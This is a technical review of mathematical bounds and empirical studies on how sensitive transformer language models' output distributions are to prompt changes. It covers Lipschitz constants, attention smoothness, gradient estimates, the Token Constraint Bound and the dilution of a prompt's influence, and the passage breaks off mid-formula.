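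Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prefix can make a single attention layer output. Their theorem uses the layer's weights and the rest of the text to identify outputs that no prefix of a given length can produce. It applies only to vectors inside one layer and does not limit the probabilities of a complete model.

Making a token the most likely one does not require a TV close to 1, except under greedy decoding. Let a be the probability of the original top token before the prefix is added, and b that of the target. With the prefix, the target is at least as likely as the old top token, so the old top token's fall and the target's rise add up to at least a − b. At least one of these changes is (a − b)/2 or more, so the TV is also at least (a − b)/2. If the original top token had a probability of 60% and the target almost none, the TV is at least about 0.30.

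Ordinary rewording offers much less control. Yang and colleagues' light paraphrases changed 6% to 14% of answers, without pushing the models towards a chosen answer. Selecting the worst of several natural wordings has a stronger effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. Bhargava and colleagues searched through sequences that nobody would write, which took one to four minutes per token on a data-centre chip for the shortest prefixes. Their models date from 2023, so the success rates may not apply to current ones. A user is unlikely to type such a prefix by accident, but any bound that holds for all prompts has to cover it.

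## Bounds computed from a transformer's weights

Measurements cover only the prompts tested, so a guarantee for every prompt has to be computed from the model's weights. The most direct method is to find the most that each operation in the network can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying these factors gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole model, which gives a bound on TV.

### From embeddings to probabilities

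A transformer starts with one vector for each token, called an embedding. Each layer updates these vectors twice. It first normalises them, which rescales each one to a standard length, then passes them through attention and adds the result to the unnormalised vectors. This addition is called a residual connection. The layer then repeats these steps with a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, in place of attention. After the last layer, the model normalises the vectors once more and multiplies them by the output matrix to produce the logits.

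Take two prompts of the same length with embeddings E and E′, and let ‖E − E′‖ be the Euclidean distance between them over all positions together. In layer l, let a(l) be a Lipschitz constant for normalisation followed by attention, and f(l) one for normalisation followed by the feed-forward network. In a model with N layers, the largest movement of any logit, e, satisfies

e ≤ u × c × (1 + a(1))(1 + f(1)) × … × (1 + a(N))(1 + f(N)) × ‖E − E′‖,

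where c is the constant of the final normalisation and u is the length of the longest row of the output matrix. Each factor contains a 1 because the residual connection passes the old vectors on unchanged. At temperature 1, TV is then at most tanh(e/2).

Some of these constants are easy to find. Multiplying by a matrix W magnifies a change by at most the largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖. A feed-forward network typically consists of two matrices, W₁ and W₂, with an activation function between them. Luo and colleagues give the constants of common activation functions, such as 1 for ReLU and about 1.13 for GELU. With GELU, the network's constant is at most 1.13 × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖.

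Normalisation is harder to bound because it magnifies short vectors. It divides a vector by √(m + ε), where m is the mean of the squared entries and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Near the zero vector, this magnifies changes by a factor of 1/√ε, which is 1,000 if ε is one millionth. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the constant is finite only because ε is positive. A trained model's hidden states are usually far from zero, where the factor is much smaller, but a bound that holds for all vectors has to use the largest factor.

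### Why attention has no global constant

Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For each position i, a head scores how well the vector x(i) matches the vector x(j) at every position j, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs a weighted average:

output(i) = V Σ P(i,j) x(j), with P(i,j) proportional to exp(x(j) · A x(i)).

The matrices A and V come from training. In language models, attention is masked, so the sum runs only over positions up to i.

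The weights P(i,j) depend on the vectors, and the longer the vectors are, the more sharply the weights can change when the vectors change slightly. If the weights were fixed, a head would be a linear map with a finite Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this form of attention, called dot-product self-attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily long.

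The simplest case shows why. Let each vector be a single number, V = 1 and A = a, and let position i attend to all n positions. If x(i) = 0, every score is 0 and the output is the plain average of the numbers. The slope of the output with respect to x(i) at this point is

a × Var(x(1), …, x(n)) + 1/n.

Moving x(i) away from 0 shifts the weights towards the larger or the smaller numbers, and the further apart the numbers are, the more the average changes. If a = 1 and the numbers are 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 66.7, and moving the first number from 0 to 0.01 moves its output by 0.67, 67 times as far. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the slope is 6,667. The slope has no upper limit because the variance has none.

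Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer with a finite Lipschitz constant. It scores two positions by the squared distance between their transformed vectors instead of by a dot product. The bound on the constant grows with the prompt length n, roughly as √n log n, and it does not apply to models that use dot-product attention.

### Bounds for vectors of limited length

A language model never receives arbitrarily long vectors. Its possible inputs are finite in number, so their vectors have a maximum length, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, note. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated what this restriction achieves. If all n vectors have length at most R, a head with masked attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most

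√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n).

When ‖A‖R² is large, the bound is about 1.7 × ‖V‖ × ‖A‖R² × √n, so it grows with the square of the radius R and the square root of the prompt length n.

Normalisation layers determine R, because they come before attention and give every vector a length that depends only on the layers' own parameters. A common type, RMSNorm, produces vectors of length √d, where d is the number of entries, if its learned scale factors are all 1. The smallest GPT-2 model uses vectors with d = 768, which would give a length of 27.7. Castin and colleagues found average lengths of about 15.5 and 21.5 in two BERT models, an older type of transformer.

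Even when the radius is known, the bound can be large because A can be large. For real text in BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues estimated a quantity that is at most ‖A‖R² and got values between about 100 and 1,000. Even with ‖A‖R² = 100, the bound for a 1,000-token prompt is about 5,500 × ‖V‖. They also give a bound that does not depend on prompt length, ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²), but it is about 2 × 10⁸⁹ × ‖V‖ when ‖A‖R² = 100.

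Castin and colleagues constructed inputs to BERT's attention layers for which the local constant (the largest slope at a particular input) grew as √n, so the worst-case growth does occur. On passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the constant grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n. In pretrained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because the model's vectors were longer in longer passages.

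Part of the growth comes from measuring Euclidean distance over the outputs at all positions together. If all n positions attend to the same token, moving that token's vector by 1 can move each of the n outputs by 1, for a total distance of √n. The model predicts the next token from the output at the last position, which moves by only 1.

### Tighter bounds for attention

Bounds for attention have improved quickly. For a prompt of n tokens, a 2024 bound by Hu and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues reproduce, contains the factor n(n + 1), while the bound by Castin and colleagues contains √n. At 1,000 tokens, these factors are about a million and about 32.

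Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, take into account where the attention actually goes. Their bound on a head's local constant is

‖V‖ × (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ m),

where X is the matrix of all input vectors, P is the matrix of attention weights, and m measures how easily those weights shift. If the two largest weights at a position are p and q, its contribution to m is at most p(1 − p + q), and m is the largest contribution of any position. The expression reaches its maximum of ½ when two tokens share the attention equally. It is about 0.03 when the top two weights are 0.98 and 0.01, and 0.001 when attention is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens.

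In a large image transformer, the new bound was tighter than the earlier ones across all heads and layers on 5,000 images. It is less clear whether language models would benefit as much. A single position that divides its attention equally between two tokens brings m to ½, and a long prompt has many positions where this can happen. When Nair made small changes to attention scores in GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, the weights moved by up to 0.4999 and 0.4995 times as much as the scores, almost the theoretical maximum of ½. The factor ‖X‖² can also grow in proportion to n. Most importantly, the bound is computed from the attention weights at a particular input, so it covers only small changes around that input.

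Yudin and colleagues also improve Castin and colleagues' bound for unmasked attention to ‖V‖√n(1 + 2‖A‖R²), which is smaller by a factor of about 1.7 when ‖A‖R² is large. This doesn't help with language models that use masked attention, because the bound for masked attention was already slightly lower. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues adds a formula for networks with arbitrary skip connections. For a standard transformer, splitting the network where its branches meet gives the product of residual factors again.

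### How the layers multiply

If each layer has a constant of 3, the product over 32 layers is 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. Even if the final normalisation and the output matrix don't increase this product, the bound TV ≤ e/2 is vacuous unless the embeddings of the two prompts are within about 10⁻¹⁵ of each other. Rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic are billions of times larger than this distance.

A constant of 3 is also optimistic. Each layer has two residual connections, so if its attention and feed-forward network each had a constant of 1, the layer's constant would be 2 × 2 = 4. If each layer's constant were 5,000, in line with the estimate for a single attention head, the product over 32 layers would be about 2 × 10¹¹⁸. To keep that product below 10, each layer's constant would have to be below about 1.07.

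The main problem is multiplying the factors, which assumes that each of the 32 layers receives the change in exactly the direction it magnifies most. Several of the individual factors are close to the best possible. The true constant of the whole network may be far smaller than this product, but Castin and colleagues cite a proof that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for plain feed-forward networks, so no efficient general method is known.

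Such huge constants can still be useful in other kinds of theorem. Meyer and colleagues prove that the number of input–output pairs that a prompt can make a transformer reproduce grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. A bound on TV depends on the Lipschitz constant itself, but their result depends on it only through its logarithm, which is about 35 for a constant of 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

### A bound from capped logits

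Another bound avoids the layers altogether. Suppose that every logit always lies between −B and B. Two prompts, however different, can then differ by at most 2B in any logit. Setting e = 2B in the bound tanh(e/(2 × temperature)) gives

TV ≤ tanh(B/temperature).

The bound tanh(B/temperature) holds for any two prompts, including prompts of different lengths. At temperature 1, it is 0.76 for B = 1 and 0.999999996 for B = 10. No smaller bound is possible for a given B, because TV is exactly tanh(B/temperature) when half the vocabulary has logit B, the other half has logit −B, and a new prompt swaps the two halves.

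Every model with a final normalisation has a cap B on the absolute value of its logits, because a logit is at most the length of the normalised hidden state times the length of a row of the output matrix. If the hidden state has length 27.7 and the rows have length 1, B is 27.7 and the bound on total variation is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ below 1.

Lowering the cap far enough to make the bound informative would prevent the model from giving any token a high probability. With B = 1 and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, a token's probability at temperature 1 can be at most about 0.005%, reached when its logit is 1 and all others are −1. For a token to reach 50%, B must be about 6, which makes the bound 0.99999.

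*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar limit on the output matrix, divided by the temperature, to bound how much a model's expected TV from the true distribution of language can exceed its average TV on the training text. This bound holds for any number of layers. Another version, based on the weights inside the layers, contains a term that grows exponentially with depth, and neither version compares two prompts.

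### Edits to real prompts

Lipschitz bounds are most informative for small changes, but replacing a token usually moves its embedding a long way. Embeddings are isolated points, so a user can't type something partway between "big" and "large". If embeddings have 768 entries with a typical size of 1, two unrelated ones are about √(2 × 768), or 39, apart. For the bound e/2 to be below 1, where e is the largest change in any logit, the Lipschitz constant from the embeddings to e would have to be below about 0.05.

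A local constant gives no guarantee over the distance between two embeddings, because the slope may be much steeper somewhere between them. Castin and colleagues' bound covers the whole distance, since it holds for all vectors up to length R and the straight line between two such vectors stays within that region. The bound is the same for all replacements at the same distance, regardless of what the words mean or how far back in the prompt they are. Bounds that shrink with distance from the prompt need a different argument.

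Inserting or deleting a token is also hard to handle because it changes the prompt's length. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* gives finite constants for attention only when the input length and mask are fixed, and the Euclidean distance between prompts of different lengths is undefined. Padding the shorter prompt makes the distance defined, but an insertion near the beginning shifts every later token by one place, so almost every position holds a different token and the distance becomes very large.

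For masked attention, Castin and colleagues' length-independent bound gives no finite limit on the effect of adding a word, a line break or an extra space that becomes its own token. For unmasked attention, the bound treats a prompt as a cloud of points and depends on how far the points must move to turn one cloud into another. Adding a token to a 1,000-token prompt then changes only about a thousandth of the cloud. Order matters in masked attention, so Castin and colleagues instead use a distance that compares only points at the same position. That distance is infinite if the two prompts don't have the same set of positions, as is the case after an insertion.

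### Training a model to have a small constant

If an ordinary model's constant is too large, developers can try to train one with a smaller constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* by removing normalisation, scaling the attention scores down further than usual and, after every training step, capping the singular values of the weight matrices.

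They also replaced the usual residual connection, x + block(x), with a weighted average, ((N − 1)/N) × x + (1/N) × block(x), where N is the number of layers. With 32 blocks that each have a constant of 3, the usual connection gives a product of 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, while the weighted average gives about 7. The benefit disappears if the blocks' own constants are large, and Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high accuracy without letting those constants grow.

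The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens in unseen text that the model ranked most likely.

| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | – |
| 10 | 21.2% | −18.2 |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | −4.6 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | −2.9 |
| 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | −3.2 |
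| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | +0.1 |

With a constant of 10, the model had a perplexity of 156, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to limit TV. That bound is probably very loose, since the model's largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

Results were better on the much easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, where a model with about 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant below 2. It had a lower loss than a larger published model whose Lipschitz constant was not limited, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the published model may not have been well tuned.

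Models with smaller constants can be more robust. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. When they altered the images to cause mistakes, the classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy. Yudin and colleagues used a milder method, a training penalty that lowers the local constant of attention but doesn't guarantee a limit on it. In an image transformer, the penalty reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8% but raised accuracy under one type of attack from 13.1% to 18.9%.

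Even a Lipschitz constant of 10 is too large to give a useful bound on the effect of replacing a token. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the root-mean-square size of a vector's entries and cap that size at 1 for embeddings. Two unrelated embeddings at the cap are about 1.4 apart, so the logits can move by a root-mean-square of up to 14. Even if no single logit moved by more than 14, the bound on TV would be tanh(7), or 0.999998, and individual logits may move further. Dividing all the logits by 10 would reduce the constant to 1, but this is the same as raising the temperature to 10, and it would flatten the predictions of a model that is already right only 21% of the time.

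## A gradient estimate tested on twelve prompt templates

Constants computed from a transformer's weights are too large to be useful, partly because they allow for the steepest slope at any possible input. Multiplying the slope at the prompt of interest by how far a rewording moves the hidden state gives a smaller number. Liu and Chu, in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, did this for eleven open-weight models to explain why prompts with the same meaning lead to different predictions. The true change can exceed their estimate.

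### Deriving the estimate

Choose a layer and a token y, such as the letter of the correct option. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of the two prompts at that layer. The remaining layers turn the hidden state into a log probability for y, which we can expand around h₀:

log p(y|h₁) − log p(y|h₀) = g · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder.

Here g is the gradient, the vector of slopes of log p(y|h) at h₀. The remainder shrinks with the square of the distance as the two hidden states approach each other. Liu and Chu drop it, on the grounds that prompts with the same meaning lie close together. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so to first order

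|log p(y|h₁) − log p(y|h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 10 apart, the estimate is 0.5, which corresponds to a change in the token's probability by a factor of at most 1.65.

Log probabilities are valid logits, because softmax at temperature 1 turns them back into the same probabilities. So if no token's log probability moves by more than e, TV is at most tanh(e/2), or 0.24 for e = 0.5. Applying this result requires a true bound on the change in log probability for every token in the vocabulary, but Liu and Chu mainly study one token per prompt, the correct answer.

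A limit on how much one token's log probability can change gives a useful bound on total variation (TV) only if that token has most of the probability. The two distributions overlap by at least the smaller of the probabilities they give that token, y. If y starts at probability p and its log probability moves by at most e, TV is at most 1 − p × exp(−e). For e = 0.1, this bound is 0.19 when p = 0.9 and 0.91 when p = 0.1.

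### Models, questions and templates

The models, all small by current standards, came from four families: GPT-2 (small, medium and large), Pythia (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters), Qwen1.5 (0.5 to 4 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). Liu and Chu drew 500 questions at random from each of four multiple-choice datasets (ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and put each question into twelve templates from an earlier sensitivity benchmark. For some tests they added 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with the last token of each reference response as y.

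The templates ask for the same thing but end differently. Four end with "Answer:", three with an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, and most of the others with the last option. A letter is a natural next token after "Answer:", but a model that simply continues text may well start a new line after the last option. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore reflect a reasonable difference in what comes next.

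### Distances between hidden states

In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between the hidden states of two templates grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but too slowly to compensate, so the estimate rose with depth, as it did in all the other models. In some GPT-2 and Pythia models, the distance dropped suddenly at certain layers, but the gradient jumped at the same layers.

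Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained on photographs of ten kinds of object. Images of the same kind of object moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. Liu and Chu conclude that language models don't cluster prompts this way and push those with the same meaning apart, which makes the estimate large.

They scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances but left the language models' vectors unscaled, which weakens the comparison. Hidden states get longer with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, and Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe growth by orders of magnitude as typical of transformers. Two vectors at an angle of 30 degrees are about 0.5 apart if their length is 1 and about 70 apart if their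 length is 135. The distance between vectors can therefore grow while the angle between them stays the same or even shrinks. Growth in length is not necessarily a defect either. Srivastava and Kanan trained models whose hidden states varied even more in size than usual, and these models reached a lower loss.

A shared last token would also explain the starting value near 0. The formulas use one vector per prompt, apparently the hidden state at the last position. Before the first layer, this vector depends only on the last token and perhaps its position, so two prompts that both end with "Answer:" have the same or nearly the same vector. Attention then brings in information from the rest of the prompt, and the vectors of any two different prompts move apart. Showing a failure to cluster would require comparing the distance between two templates for one question with the distance between two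 questions in one template.

The estimate fails as a bound in the early layers. It is near 0 there because the differences at the other positions have not yet reached the last position, even though the predictions for the two prompts can differ greatly.

### Why the estimate is not a bound

Dropping the remainder is safe only if the gradient hardly changes between h₀ and h₁, which is doubtful for hidden states 70 apart. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number h and two tokens have logits h and 0. At h = 5, the first token has a probability of 0.993 and the gradient of its log probability is only 0.0067. If a new prompt moves h to −5, a distance of 10, the estimate is 0.067. The log probability actually falls by 5, about 75 times as much, and TV is 0.99.

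In general, a guaranteed bound needs the largest gradient anywhere on the line between the two hidden states. For the vector that the model multiplies by the output matrix, the gradients at the two endpoints are enough. The log probability is a concave function of that vector, so it lies on or below its tangent. The gradient at h₀ therefore limits how far the log probability can rise, and the gradient at h₁ limits how far it can fall. The larger of the two gives a valid bound, which is 9.9 in the example. But anyone who has both vectors has already run the model on both prompts and can compute TV exactly, so the estimate can help explain a shift but doesn't make it easier to measure.

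Liu and Chu acknowledge that the first-order approximation may introduce errors, and plan to add second-order terms. More terms would not solve another problem with their argument, which is that a large upper bound is compatible with no shift at all. The estimate assumes that the hidden state moves in the direction that changes the log probability most. In the 768-dimensional hidden space of the smallest GPT-2, an equally large movement in a random direction typically has about 1/28 of this effect. The estimate also varies between layers, while the change in the prediction is a single number. If the inequality held at every layer, the lowest estimate would be the tightest bound, and higher values in later layers would only be looser bounds on the same change.

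Their data contain a counterexample. When they used a random digit as y instead of an option letter, the estimate rose, but the measured change in log probability was much smaller. The estimate rose because of the gradient, which at the output matrix equals the token's row minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. This difference is close to zero for a token with nearly all the probability and usually large for an unlikely one.

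*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports a similar result for another internal measure. In tests on 50 open-source models, minor prompt changes greatly altered how the models combined the input words, even when the final output stayed the same.

### Which modifications move the hidden state most

Liu and Chu then altered one template in seven ways, with three variants of each. The gradient at the original prompt is the same for all these modifications, so ranking them by distance also ranks them by the estimate.

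| Modifications compared | Larger distance |
|---|---|
| Moving the closing instruction to the front, or shifting a few tokens by one place | Moving the instruction, in every case |
| Typos, formatting errors, or replacing one to three words with equivalents | Typos, then formatting errors, then replaced words, in most cases |
| A synonym in the first half of the template, or one in the second half | Second half in Pythia, GPT-2 large, Llama 3.2 1B and the smaller Qwen1.5 models; first half in Qwen1.5-4B and the smaller GPT-2 models; about equal in Llama 3.2 3B |
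| Synonyms, or shifted and reordered tokens | Contradictory |

The main text reports, based on Qwen1.5-4B, that shifted and reordered tokens are more disruptive than synonyms, but the appendix reports that synonyms are more disruptive in all cases. The seven modifications therefore can't be fully ranked. The clearest result is that typos move the hidden state more than paraphrases do. Romanou and colleagues found the same order for accuracy losses in most of their models. Liu and Chu attribute the larger effect to the way typos break words into different tokens.

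### Sensitivity scores and the effect of templates

To relate the estimate to answers, Liu and Chu used PromptSensiScore, the share of template pairs, averaged over questions, in which one template leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. With twelve templates, the score can't exceed 0.55, which it reaches when every question gets six right and six wrong answers. Under greedy decoding, the score is a lower bound on the average TV between templates.

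Within each model family, models with a higher estimate, averaged over layers, also had a higher score. This is some evidence that the estimate tracks real sensitivity. However, each family has only two or three models, and these also differ in size and accuracy, either of which could affect both the estimate and the score.

They also fitted a regression that predicts the next token's logit from the template and the question. In every model except GPT-2 small and medium, the template explained much more of the variance than the question did. This doesn't show that templates change the probabilities more than questions do, because a template that raises all logits by the same amount adds to this variance but leaves the distribution unchanged. The templates' different endings could also account for part of the effect.

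### Making the hidden states coincide

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which Liu and Chu ran a model on prompt A, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from prompt B, and ran the remaining layers. They compared the log probability of the correct answer with its value in an ordinary run on B. The table shows the average difference for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge.

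| Layer of the replacement | Mean difference in log probability | Equivalent factor in probability |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| One quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The replacement reduced the difference in all eleven models and on all four question sets, and deeper replacements always reduced it more. Unlike the inequality, the experiment measures an actual change in the output and needs no approximation. It shows that the difference between the hidden states causes part of the difference between the predictions.

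The replacement changes the direction of the hidden state as well as its distance from the other prompt's hidden state, so it does not establish Liu and Chu's conclusion that distance is the cause. A test of distance would have to move the hidden state by equal amounts in different directions, or only part of the way towards the other prompt's. The larger effect at deeper layers is unsurprising, since replacing the vector just before the output matrix would make the two predictions identical in any model.

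Replacing the hidden states at every position would have given the later layers identical inputs and reduced the difference to exactly zero. Because some difference remained, the experiment evidently replaced only part of the hidden states, probably those at the last position, and later layers could still bring in information from the rest of prompt A. In Qwen1.5-4B, 43% of the difference remained after a replacement halfway through the layers. By contrast, when Csordás and colleagues erased the hidden states of individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, erasures in the upper half of the layers had little effect on the answers to their example questions.

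Even these measured differences do not determine the total variation. A factor of 12 could raise the probability of the correct answer from 8% to nearly 100%, or from 0.08% to about 1%.

### The Token Constraint Bound

The Token Constraint Bound, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, introduced, needs only one prompt. They describe it as the largest movement of the final hidden state that leaves the leading prediction without significant change. Let o(i) be the probability of token i, w(i) its row in the output matrix (its output embedding), and μ the average of all rows weighted by their probabilities. The bound is

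δ = ε / √(Σ o(i)² ‖w(i) − μ‖²),

where ε is the change in the distribution that the user is willing to tolerate. The square root is the overall size of the slopes of all the probabilities with respect to the hidden state. Each slope is the gradient of the token's log probability, w(i) − μ, multiplied by the token's probability.

The formula links stability to the geometry of the output embeddings. When the hidden state moves, the odds between two tokens change only through the difference between their embeddings. If the likely tokens have similar embeddings, their logits move together and the probabilities stay almost the same. Liu and colleagues illustrated this by holding the probabilities fixed and moving the embeddings of the ten strongest competitors towards or away from that of the leading token. For 90% of prompts, δ rose when the embeddings moved closer and fell when they moved apart.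 This tests the formula more than a model, because in a model changing the embeddings would also change the probabilities.

Like the estimate by Liu and Chu, δ is valid only to first order. It also measures the change in the distribution by Euclidean distance, which can be tiny when TV is large. If a model spreads its probability evenly over half of a 152,064-token vocabulary after one prompt and over the other half after another, TV is 1 but the Euclidean distance is only about 0.005.

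δ also differs from the distance at which the leading token changes. That distance is easy to compute exactly. It is the smallest value, across all competing tokens, of the logit gap to the leading token divided by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. The table compares δ with this distance for a vocabulary of two tokens whose embeddings are 1 apart, with ε = 1, the value Liu and colleagues used throughout.

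| Probability of the leading token | δ | Movement that changes the leading token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 708 | 6.9 |

A smaller ε would shrink δ in proportion, but with ε = 0.01, δ would still be slightly too large in the last row. Liu and colleagues use δ mainly to compare prompts, and its scale matters less for that purpose.

Comparisons of δ can also mislead, because δ is large both for very confident predictions and for very uncertain ones. On 309 varied prompts, δ in Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens (1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities) and −0.40 with the gap between the two highest logits, so a higher δ tended to go with a weaker lead for the top token. On 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions, the correlation was only 0.08 with the number of tokens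 and 0.62 with the logit gap. Among confident predictions, δ therefore behaves more like a measure of how secure the leading token is.

Liu and colleagues also used δ to choose prompts. Selecting for both accuracy and a high δ gave an average accuracy of 72%, and 65% under the worst of several small alterations. Selecting for a high probability of the target answer gave 70% on average and 40% in the worst case. The higher worst-case accuracy with δ suggests that it is a useful indicator of robustness, though it does not guarantee robustness to any particular rewording.

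δ can be high even when the answer is wrong. In one arithmetic problem about a man who trims branches, accuracy was 100% and δ was 8.2. Adding the irrelevant fact that he works seven days a week reduced accuracy to 0% and raised δ to 47. With an instruction to use algebra and no worked examples, δ reached 49,450 and the answer was still wrong.

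## How a difference in the prompt fades as text accumulates

The bounds so far don't depend on how far back the changed words are. In a long conversation, an instruction may be thousands of tokens before the one being predicted, and the model also divides its attention among the tokens in between. This suggests a bound that shrinks as text accumulates.

### One symbol in a long input

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one symbol of an n-symbol input, other than the last, moves the final hidden state at the last position by at most C/n. The constant C depends on the weights and the number of layers but not on n.

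The proof starts by bounding the attention weights. If every attention score lies between −A and A, softmax over n positions gives each position a weight of at most exp(2A)/(n − 1). In the first layer, the other positions therefore take in only about 1/n of the change. In each later layer, they still give the changed position a weight of order 1/n, and the changes they pick up from one another are already of order 1/n. A fixed number of layers multiplies these changes by a fixed factor, so they remain of order 1/n. Hahn's written proof omits the shift in the attention weights themselves, but that shift also adds up to order 1/n, so the result still holds.

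The argument assumes that the number of layers does not grow with n, that the attention scores lie between −A and A, and that the operations at each position have finite Lipschitz constants. In a 1,001-token input, increasing A from 1 to 5 raises the maximum share of attention one position can receive from 0.7% to 96%.

Hahn applied the result to tasks in which every symbol matters, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the right answer but hardly moves the transformer's output on a long string, so its predictions approach random guessing. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a single state, does not have this limit. Hahn also notes that the result is asymptotic. For any maximum length, there is a transformer that handles every input up to that length perfectly.

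In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) found ways around the limit. For the task of reporting whether the first symbol of a string is 1, their transformer scores the first position higher than the others by c, which gives it a weight of exp(c)/(exp(c) + n − 1). For a fixed c, this weight shrinks as n grows, and the output probability approaches ½. Multiplying the scores by ln n keeps the weight from shrinking towards zero. With c = 1, the weight becomes n/(2n − 1), which never falls below one half. Layer normalisation also helps, because it can scale a tiny difference between hidden states back up to a fixed size. This works at every length only if ε, the small number in its denominator, is zero.

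Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers learn this first-symbol task well, although the 1/n bound predicts that they should struggle. Transformers rarely learn to depend on every symbol at once. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer does depend on every symbol of a long input, tiny random changes to its weights substantially alter its predictions, which makes such solutions hard to find in training. A trained model can therefore react strongly to a few tokens of a long prompt, but probably not to all of them.

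### Dilution and relay

Xiang extends the argument from single symbols to whole prompts and to the architecture of most current language models. When two prompts of at most P tokens are each followed by the same t tokens of text, any difference between the hidden states at the last token must come from the prompts. If the model wrote its own text after each prompt, the texts would also differ, and that alone could make the hidden states differ.

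Let D be the spread of the attention scores, the highest score that a token gives to any position minus the lowest. The i-th token after the prompt gives the prompt a share of its attention of at most

P × exp(D)/(P + i).

Xiang calls this decline in the prompt's share of attention "dilution". If all scores are equal, D is 0, and a 20-token prompt receives 10% of the attention when 180 tokens follow it and 1% when 1,980 do.

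Relay works against dilution. In the first layer, the tokens after the prompt have the same embeddings in both runs, so a difference can reach them only directly from the prompt. Each of them then carries a trace of it, and from the second layer on, later tokens can pick up the difference from these traces as well. Let d(l, i) be the distance between the two hidden states at the i-th token after layer l. Xiang proves that

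d(l, i) ≤ K₁ × d(l − 1, i) + (K₂/i) × Σ d(l − 1, j) + K₃ × P/i,

where the sum runs over the tokens j from 1 to i, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ depend on the weights. The three terms stand for the difference already present at the same token, the relay through other tokens, and the direct influence of the prompt.

After the first layer, only the direct term remains, so the distance is of order P/i. Adding up P/j over all tokens up to i gives about P × ln i, so relay contributes a term of order P × (ln i)/i in the second layer. Every further layer adds another factor of ln i. The final normalisation and the output matrix change the constant but not the rate. For a model with L layers, this gives

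TV ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1)/t,

where C depends on the weights and the depth, but not on P or t. The inequality holds for every text of t tokens, and Xiang also adds it up over several successive predictions.

The theorem's first condition is that the attention scores are bounded. Normalisation guarantees this in most current models, but the condition fails in models that multiply the scores by ln n or subtract a penalty that grows with distance. The second condition is that the vectors entering the normalisation layers stay away from zero, where normalisation magnifies differences most. Xiang checked this on sample texts and found that the vectors stay well away from zero in the Pythia models but come close to it in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

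Unlike the Lipschitz bounds for masked attention, the theorem can handle prompts of different lengths, such as a prompt with and without an extra line break. This works for models that encode only the relative distance between tokens, because the distances among the tokens after the prompt are the same in both runs.

To find out whether a better proof could remove the logarithms, Xiang solved a simplified model exactly. Every token attends equally to all visible tokens, and each layer multiplies the difference it reads by a gain g. The difference is g × P/(P + i) after one layer and

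P/(P + i) × (2g + g² × h)

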